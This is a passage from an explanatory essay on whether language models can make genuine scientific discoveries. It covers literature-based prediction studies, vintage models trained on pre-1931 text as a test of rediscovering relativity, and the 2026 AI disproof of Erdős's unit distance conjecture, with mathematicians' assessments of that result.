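Models did something similar on other tasks. A model trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, particularly with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

These results go further than the two-hop experiments in one respect, because no document or pair of documents contained the answer. But the models had already learned about Paris and roughly how far it is from other cities, so the further training only had to attach a new name to that information. The experiment didn't test whether a model can infer the existence of something nobody had described, which would be much harder.

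### Predicting results before anyone published them

In real science, researchers can hide later papers from a model and check whether it predicts the discoveries in them. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) did this for materials in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. Their system was much simpler than a language model. It gave each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusted the lists so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers.

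Researchers trained a word-embedding model on about 3.3 million abstracts, then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of the word "thermoelectric". Thermoelectric materials turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some materials ranked highly even though no abstract had linked them to thermoelectricity. They ranked highly because they appeared near words that also appeared near known thermoelectrics, such as terms for a type of compound or an electronic property. Those words played the same role as Swanson's B terms, without anyone having to choose them.

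To test the rankings, the researchers trained separate versions of the model on abstracts published before various cut-off years. The 50 highest-ranked unstudied materials were on average about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, one of today's better thermoelectrics, would have ranked in the top five several years before anyone reported it as a thermoelectric.

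This test counts a prediction as a success if scientists later studied the material, which they may do because it is promising or because it resembles what they already work on. In *Accelerating science with human-aware AI*, Sourati and Evans (2023) gave prediction systems information about which scientists worked on which subjects, and the systems became up to 400 per cent better at predicting future discoveries. The systems improved because they were predicting what scientists were in a position to think of. The connections that matter most for this question are those no scientist is close to making, and they can't be counted as successes under this kind of test until somebody makes them.

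Sourati and Evans also reversed their method to favour promising ideas that scientists were unlikely to reach on their own. These ideas are closer to what Swanson was looking for, but they are harder to check against the historical record because few people have pursued them.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) later compared language models directly with specialists, using a test called BrainBench. Experts wrote a second version of recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal, changing the results but keeping the background and methods, so that each abstract remained coherent. For example, a study that found more activity in a brain region might now report less. The person or model then had to pick the real abstract. For the models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of both versions and counted the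 lower one as the model's choice.

The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and 171 human experts were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the models' lead over chance was more than twice the experts'. The people who reported the most expertise in the topic still scored only 66 per cent. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, which suggests that they were also using the background and methods.

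This is good evidence that models pick up regularities across a field that its specialists don't use, at least when the specialists judge an abstract quickly. It is weaker evidence of deep understanding. In a follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing, and it did about as well as the experts. A model that small can't explain much neuroscience, but it may have learned which kinds of result usually follow from which kinds of experiment. Experienced researchers also develop this sense, from far fewer papers.

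BrainBench also gives the model the right result as one of two options. A model that can tell a real finding from an altered one could help researchers decide which experiment to run first. Swanson had no pair of abstracts to choose between, and his hardest task was thinking to connect fish oil with Raynaud's.

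## Can a model reach a discovery that its training text does not contain?

The study of thermoelectric materials hid a few years of papers from a model and checked what it could predict. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed hiding more than a century of text. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this could test for general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026) discusses another version, in which the text stops at 1901 and the model has to find special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

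General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its central equation is

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it. The constant κ sets how strong the effect is. A model that derived this equation, or an equivalent one, would clearly have made the discovery. Suggesting that gravity might have something to do with geometry would not be enough, because no predictions follow from it.

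Other researchers have worked out a fuller protocol, the Einstein Test. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it. The testers point the AI system to a problem that scientists of the time had not solved. If the system requests an experiment that people could have run at the time, the experts supply the result. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

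The opening hint is hard to get right. One suggested prompt is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of special relativity, so this prompt gives away much of the answer. The protocol also doesn't specify how many discoveries a system would have to reproduce.

### Models trained only on old text

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call language models trained only on historical text "vintage". They trained their own 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings published before 1931.

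TypewriterLM's training text stops earlier, at 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English text, repeating the text about two and a half times. Nearly 98 per cent of it came from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built two smaller models with 3.29 billion parameters each. Hla trained the first, GPT-1900, only on text from before 1900. *GPT-1905* describes the second as trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity or the photon.

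Talkie's developers planned a much larger successor, about as capable as GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Newer vintage models have appeared in other languages, including the Classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on the same tests:

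| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy school science questions right | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |

The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would get about a quarter right. The last column covers events from before each model's cutoff. An event counted as recalled if the chat version of the model gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

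### What they make of later events and later physics

Researchers can check a cutoff by measuring how improbable later events are according to the model. Luo and colleagues gave the models descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and calculated

bits per byte = −Σ ln p(token) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

This is the loss rescaled by the text's length in bytes, which makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. For the vintage models, it began to rise shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern Llama model it stayed flat or fell slightly. Talkie's developers found a similar rise with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

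Talkie's forecasts in conversation mostly extrapolate from its own time. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks …* quotes its predictions that Europe would have a billion inhabitants and that steamships would link London and New York in ten days. When asked about a second world war, it predicted that one was unlikely but listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Both pairs later fought. But the answer allows for both war and peace, and a newspaper reader in 1930 could have given it.

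Talkie's developers also tested it on Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after Talkie's cutoff. Its correct programs were all one-liners or small changes to an example it had seen. The best one decoded a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote it by changing an addition to a subtraction, which required recognising that decoding reverses encoding and expressing this in an unfamiliar notation. This is real transfer, but it is a very small step compared with a new theory.

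Hla tried to get further with physics. He gave a model trained on pre-1900 text descriptions of phenomena that people could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's explanation of 1905, that light of frequency ν arrives in packets of energy hν, where h is a constant. An electron then leaves the metal with at most

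E = hν − W

where W is the energy it needs to escape. So brighter light frees more electrons without making them faster, and light below a certain frequency frees none.

The model's remark contains none of this. It doesn't link energy to frequency, so it can't explain why faint violet light ejects electrons from a metal when bright red light fails to. Newton had defended the idea that light consists of separate bodies in print in 1704, so the model could have picked it up from books. And someone who already knows the answer can easily pick out the most promising sentence from many failed attempts. 张 concludes that most attempts failed and that the model largely imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

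Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. A person in a closed elevator that is far out in space and accelerating steadily upwards would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Part of Einstein's achievement was to think of this situation and see that it mattered. A model that started from the elevator and reached relativity would have completed his reasoning, but it would have been given the thought experiment rather than thinking of it itself.

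### Why failure is weak evidence

All of these models are less capable than a physicist of 1911 or a leading model of today. Talkie gets little more than half of easy school science questions right, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters, gets 77.4 per cent. If a model can't reliably answer questions for schoolchildren, its failure to discover relativity is very weak evidence that relativity couldn't be discovered from the text.

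Modern test questions put vintage models at some disadvantage. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, so that someone baking cookies might instead be baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent but still scored much higher.

*Chronologic* (2026) tested models on the past. On knowledge questions, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie did much better when the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, and its base version came first in every category. Some of that lead came from style, since many of the answers were long enough for period prose to reveal which was correct. But the difference between the two tests suggests that Talkie learned more about its era than it can express in its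 answers.

Poor scans are part of the problem, because software has to turn images of old books' pages into text. Talkie's developers found that training on text from ordinary scanning software gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Scanning errors probably do more damage to equations than to novels, because one misread symbol can change an equation's meaning.

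The supply of old text is also limited. Microsoft's recent model was trained on about 115 times as many tokens as Talkie. Talkie's developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the leading model of 2022. That would still be around a thirtieth of Microsoft's total, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Developers may therefore never be able to run the pure form of Hassabis's test on a model as capable as today's best.

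### Why success can mislead

A vintage model might also succeed because its training text accidentally included the answer. This problem is called leakage, and it is common in collections of old documents. A book from 1925 may have a preface written for its 1960 edition. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and later editors add footnotes. Talkie's developers built a classifier to find such material, but their model still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

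Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their largest collection. It dates some journals by the year the series began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. Scientific journals often run for decades, so this fault would be especially damaging in a test about physics.

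Recall tests found little leakage, but they can miss much of it. TypewriterLM's versions correctly recalled at most 0.1 per cent of events from after their cutoffs under strict marking and 0.6 per cent under looser marking, and Talkie's highest figure was 0.9 per cent. However, Talkie recalled only 53 per cent of events from before its cutoff under the looser marking, and a model that fails to recall much of what it read will also fail to recall much of what leaked. The tests also used famous events from Wikipedia, so they might not detect that a model had read about relativity in a physics journal.

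Even a little text from after 1913 would be enough to spoil the test. If one in ten thousand of TypewriterLM's training tokens were from after that year, they would total 5.4 million tokens, or about 50 books. One popular account of relativity among those books could supply the central idea.

Later training can also introduce modern knowledge. Talkie's developers trained it to hold conversations partly on old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge made it somewhat anachronistic. Luo and colleagues took more care when training the chat versions of TypewriterLM. Every training answer was built from a passage published before 1913 and could contain only words from that passage, apart from a short list of common function words.

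Testers can't rely on telling a modern model to forget what happened after 1911. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when it bears on the question only indirectly. For example, a model might avoid mentioning Einstein but still reason from the assumption that he was right.

A failure by a larger vintage model would be more informative, but larger models need more text, which is harder to check, and they memorize more of any later text that has leaked in. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a worse problem with scale. For a correct equation to be convincing, the developers would therefore have to search the training text for the answer, and the model should also reproduce other discoveries from after its cutoff, since a single leaked book is unlikely to explain them all.

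### Hiding the names instead of the date

Researchers can test a current model by disguising the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field, then ask models to work out the solution. The model's training text includes the discovery, so the disguise has to be good enough to stop the model from recognising it.

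*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment on how much the names matter when a model identifies what the study calls a reinterpretation. In a reinterpretation, scientists keep a theory's predictions but drop part of the machinery behind them. For example, Lorentz explained the behaviour of light using an undetectable medium, the aether, and Einstein obtained the same formulas without one. A 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two accounts was the reinterpretation. The researchers used three historical episodes and two constructed ones, and ran each 12 times under each condition.

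| Episode | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names removed, the model did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, whether or not it saw how well each account fitted the data. Relativity was the exception, and the researchers think the model recognised it from the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which looks the same whatever the symbols are called. Without relativity, the model scored 35 per cent on the disguised episodes when shown the fit statistics.

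The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers. But their table shows that names also helped a great deal on the two constructed episodes, which the model presumably hadn't read about. A reader can tell from a name such as "aether" what kind of thing a quantity is, and a physicist would also find a theory harder to judge if every term were replaced by an arbitrary label. So disguising the names may remove useful meaning as well as prevent recall.

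Five episodes are too few to settle this, and repeating each one 12 times doesn't make them 60 independent cases. The model is much weaker than the best current ones. Choosing the better of two finished theories is also far easier than inventing one, so even a perfect score on disguised episodes would not answer Hassabis's question.

### Did relativity need a leap that text can't supply?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models would fail even with better data. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He argues that models have learned induction and are rapidly learning deduction, but that general relativity depended on abduction.

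He argues that induction could not have been enough because there was almost nothing to learn from. Newton's theory assumed that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. That is one part in 30,000 of a full circle after some 415 orbits. Astronomers attributed the excess to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Training changes a model by correcting its prediction errors, and a model that made the same predictions as Newton's theory would have had almost none to correct.

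Deduction could not have supplied the theory's starting assumptions either, because deduction needs assumptions to begin with. In Zahavy's account, Einstein got the crucial one by imagining what a falling person would feel. Someone who falls from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in an accelerating elevator feels something just like gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same phenomenon, an idea physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks a system trained only on text can't reach such an assumption this way, and proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and observe what happens.

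He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also grants that it might identify the conflict between the fixed speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism and Newton's idea of universal time. The disagreement is therefore about where the assumptions come from, and it depends on how much of the answer was already in print.

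Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911. In Zahavy's history, which follows the historian John Norton, Einstein reached the equivalence principle in 1907 while writing a review of relativity. He published the idea in that review, so a model trained on everything in print by 1911 would already have been given the leap that Zahavy says it can't make. The model would still have to work out, as Einstein did in 1912, that the mathematics of curved spaces was the right tool. That mathematics was also in print, from Bernhard Riemann's work half a century earlier, but Einstein needed help with it from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. A model trained on both the physics and the mathematics could make the link without such help, although the two-hop experiments suggest that it might not.

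The rest of Einstein's work on general relativity was largely a search for the right equation. In 1913, he and Grossmann nearly had it, but rejected it because they wrongly believed that it disagreed with Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. The mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy himself thinks current systems could find an error like this by dropping assumptions one at a time and checking what follows.

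For special relativity, the printed record came even closer. Einstein's theory relates the time t′ measured by a moving clock to the time t and position x measured by someone at rest:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the clock's speed and c is the speed of light. For a clock moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, t′ is 0.8 times t. By 1904 Lorentz had published what other physicists needed to calculate that number. Henri Poincaré called t′ a "fictitious time", but Einstein took it to be the time the moving clock really shows.

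This history partly supports Zahavy, because Lorentz and Poincaré had the equations but did not take the last step, and no further data would have forced them to. It also weakens his argument, because that step meant reading an existing formula differently, which required no new sensation. 虎嗅网's article also expects a model to fail, arguing from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn that it would judge ideas by the standards of its training text and so never question absolute time. But the training text also contained doubts about absolute time. Ernst Mach had attacked it in a book published in 1883 and translated into English ten years later.

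Zahavy also infers too quickly that scarce data means a missing signal. Conflicts between a theory's parts can show that it needs to change, even if every prediction succeeds. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reviews eight concepts in particle physics and finds that four arose this way, without any measurement that required them. Physicists introduced charm, for example, so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out in the theory, and experimenters found the particle later. Looking for contradictions and working out what would remove them is close to the deductive work that Zahavy thinks machines can do. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for this work, but later training can, and models with such training have now settled famous open problems in mathematics. Zahavy acknowledges that mathematics may need a different kind of leap, since its objects are not physical.

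His doubts about prediction have better support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law. According to 张, it learned to predict the orbits but didn't find the law. The researchers could extract only a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. The model had plenty of data and a real signal, but what it learned only worked case by case. Its training data contained no physics texts, however, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has Newton, Lorentz and Mach in its training text.

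A better test of Zahavy's claim would use only training text from before 1907 for general relativity, or before 1905 for special relativity, and leave the elevator thought experiment out of the prompt. GPT-1905 has the right cutoff for special relativity, but it has less than a third of Talkie's parameters and was trained only on English text, while Einstein, Lorentz and Poincaré published much of their work in German, Dutch and French.

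## Have models made discoveries by knowing more than any one person?

Vintage models are weak partly because there is so little old text to train on. Today's leading models have far more, so researchers can ask whether they have found anything that nobody knew. For several years they seemed not to have, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed his guests to explain why. He said that the models had memorised nearly everything people know, and that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2025 that "these models haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery".

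### The answers people gave in 2025

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who passed the question on in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure. The serious idea behind the joke is that a chatbot only answers the question it is given, so a connection may go unused until someone asks for it.

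The essayist Gwern developed a similar idea in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model's parameters are frozen after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts, and it does nothing between prompts. People keep thinking about what they know, and occasionally notice a link they weren't looking for. Gwern suggested imitating this with a loop in which software draws two facts at random, one model looks for a link between them, and another judges whether the link is interesting. Interesting links are added to the store of facts, so later draws can combine them with other facts.

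A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which would yield nothing useful. Gwern calls the cost of searching them a "daydreaming tax" and guesses that it could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. LessWrong readers discussing *LLM Daydreaming* pointed out that a model that doesn't make discoveries in practice may still be able to make them.

Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, was more pessimistic. Slashdot reported that he thought models only fill in the gaps between existing facts, which he called "manifold filling". He argued that a model would have to question its own training data and pursue counterintuitive ideas to make real breakthroughs.

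If Tabarrok or Gwern was right, models should start to make discoveries once people give them good questions and enough time to search. If Wolf was right, models should do badly wherever the experts are mistaken, because the training text contains the same mistakes.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that no AI discovery would be indisputable any time soon, because experts disagree about what counts as novel or useful. It considered pure mathematics the most likely place for early success, since a computer can check a proof. In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described a small example. He needed to track how close the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix came to 1. After half an hour of suggestions and corrections, GPT-5 proposed adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.9 adds 10 to this sum and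 one of 0.999 adds 1,000, so the sum grows large when any of them gets close to 1. The idea worked. Aaronson would have called it clever if a student had suggested it, but he couldn't rule out that GPT-5 had seen the same or a similar construction in its training text.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a far more famous question, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n dots on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of dots spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

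Erdős saw that the same grid can contain more unit pairs if the unit is longer than the spacing between neighbours. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, works through a grid of 23 by 23 dots, 529 in all. If the unit is the length of a knight's move in chess, one step across and two up, the grid contains 1,848 unit pairs, compared with 1,012 if the unit is the ordinary spacing. A knight's move has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5. A squared length of 65 gives 2,536 pairs, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each dot can have partners in more directions.

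With ever larger grids and well-chosen lengths, the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + c / log log n)

where c is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, and he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The model disproved it by constructing arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many dots there are. According to OpenAI (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, with no special training for this one.

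### From a grid to larger number systems

To see what the model did, it helps to treat the dot at position (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, mathematicians call these the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To find a step of squared length 65, which is 5 × 13, take one factor from each pair and multiply them:

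(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

These are the two kinds of step in the grid example. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of choices, but it also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to be bigger.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, gives a rough calculation of this trade-off in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Suppose we use t primes, all of size about T, in a number system of degree D. The degree measures how many whole numbers it takes to specify one member of the system, so the Gaussian integers have degree 2. Under ideal conditions there are Dt/2 choices to make. Each choice doubles the number of partners a dot has and multiplies the number of dots by about T. So

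n ≈ T^(Dt/2)

number of unit pairs ≈ n × 2^(Dt/2) ≈ n^(1 + log 2 / log T)

Erdős kept the degree at 2, so he could get more choices only by using more primes. The number of small primes is limited, so T had to grow, and the gain in the exponent, log 2 / log T, shrank towards zero.

OpenAI's model instead kept the primes fixed and increased the degree. For example, the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers, form a system of degree 4. Each is still a complex number, so it is still a dot on the sheet. In systems of higher degree, a single prime can split into more factors, so the number of choices grows while T stays the same, and the gain doesn't shrink.

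However, larger number systems usually lose unique factorisation, so a chosen set of factors may not multiply to any number in the system. Mathematicians sort such products into classes, and the number of classes is called the class number. If there are far more products than classes, some class must contain many products, and dividing these by one another gives the steps the construction needs. So the class number must not grow faster than the number of choices.

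Class field theory, a branch of number theory, supplies suitable systems. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build an infinite tower of number systems, each containing the one before, in which this loss stays under control. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof by using a single prime, 101, which splits completely at every level of one such tower and provides all the choices. The model had used several primes, which made its argument more complicated than necessary.

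The simplified proof raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014114. Emmerich then treated Sawin's choice of primes as an optimisation problem and reached 1.0152 with a search that took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. The record on Tao's blog in July was about 1.0358, and Emmerich mentions reports of slightly more than 1.036. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a running list of the records, describes one intermediate step as joint work by a person and ChatGPT. Nobody knows the true exponent, but it can't exceed 4/3.

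The new arrangements beat Erdős's grid only when n is enormous. If we take the two formulas at face value, an arrangement with an exponent of 1.0358 doesn't overtake the grid until n has about a hundred million digits. Drawing examples or searching for them by computer could therefore hardly have suggested that Erdős was wrong.

### Why nobody had found it

Alon and colleagues also published their individual reactions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because one good mathematician had to meet four unlikely conditions: spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth exploring other number systems, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable towers exist. The first three conditions are about how people decide to spend their time, and only the last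 is about knowledge. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

Will Sawin explains why even someone who tried other number systems might have given up. The natural approach is to pick one larger system and repeat Erdős's argument in it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound in any such system, so nothing suggests that still larger ones would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many number systems of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suspects that AI systems have an advantage because they can keep working on such approaches without getting overwhelmed.

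Daniel Litt puts more weight on specialisation. The solution may have needed ideas from a field that most people working on the problem didn't know, or those people may have fixed on a wrong belief about the answer. If so, he writes, mathematics has missed out on some good work because incentives push researchers into narrow fields. He also notes that mathematicians choose a few questions to understand deeply, while AI systems have had their best results by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

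Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had brought the same experts together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's solution. If she is right, the proof went beyond what any one of them would have done, but not beyond what they could do as a group. But her thought experiment gives the group two hints. Asking them to look for a counterexample tells them that the conjecture may be false, and choosing experts in number theory tells them where to look. As she says, nobody had a reason to make that request or choose those experts without the model's proof.

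Arul Shankar was more impressed. He read the model's chain of thought and found that it mostly tried to construct a counterexample to a conjecture that most experts believed. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas until it reached the crucial one, and then worked out the proof methodically. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". This counts against Wolf's prediction, because the model went against the common view in its training text. Quanta Magazine reports a similar case, in which an AI system found a mathematical object that could not exist, according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

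### How much was already in print?

Much of the unit distance proof had already appeared in work on other problems. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, following a suggestion by two other mathematicians. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Others had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. But no published work had used number systems of ever higher degree to place dots on a flat sheet.

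Wood objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite this earlier work. If a person had written it, she says, readers would assume the author didn't know the earlier papers and had reinvented their ideas. But a language model is in some sense familiar with all of them. Victor Wang, another commentator, says the model's chain of thought probably shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. So the model added the connection between these ideas and Erdős's problem, along with the details that made it work. Patel had asked for this kind of discovery, in which the ideas were public but nobody had connected them.

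That same month, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used the technique to disprove another well-known conjecture of Erdős, with number systems of growing degree. According to the conjecture, if you take a set of n numbers and list all the sums of two of them, then all the products, at least one of the lists must have close to n² different entries. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues constructed sets for which both lists have fewer than n^(2−c) different entries, for a fixed c above zero. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) attributes this proof mostly to people, and says the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find.

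Tao describes a possible intermediate step for the unit distance problem, found with the help of Anthropic's model Mythos. It needs only square roots of ordinary primes and no towers, and it gives a bound between Erdős's and the new one. He can easily imagine people or AI finding this step first, as a natural extension of Erdős's grid, and later improving it to the full result. The new idea was therefore not very far from the old one, although nobody had got from one to the other in 80 years.

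### Measuring a proof by its hints

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also writing in Alon and colleagues, has a way to make "not very great" more precise. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert given no hints could try every possible set of hints. With 10 bits of hints there are about a thousand sets to try, and with 40 bits about a trillion. Hints that help with many problems, such as "look for a counterexample", get short codes, while peculiar ones get long codes. Gowers would also add a penalty for a hint that contradicts what experts expect.

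For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that an expert would first need the hint that the conjecture is false, and then the hint that Erdős's grid is worth generalising. Sawin supplied a third hint, to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full set of hints would be fairly short, even if the expert needed a few more. He guesses that another famous proof about distances between points, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have required a much longer set because it used several surprising ideas.

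On this account, AI has an advantage in problems whose solutions need few hints. A model that knows most of mathematics already has the techniques the hints refer to, and it can try many unpromising directions. But each extra bit doubles the number of directions, so trying more of them soon stops being enough. Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine reaching one through persistence and luck without a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and he expected models to produce results that would be harder to explain away.

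### The results that followed

Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems by early August. One of them concerned quantum games, and Yuen says in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he had spent a couple of years on that subject in graduate school. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) builds on known constructions apart from one "decisive new idea", which its acknowledgments attribute entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

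In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven yielded a result. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to the *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

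Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, so models are not limited to the kind of success that Gowers found reassuring. This doesn't refute his account, because a proof of a true statement may also need few hints. *Scientific American* expected mathematicians to need months to work out which proofs contained important new ideas and which mostly combined existing techniques, but early opinions are available on two of the biggest results.

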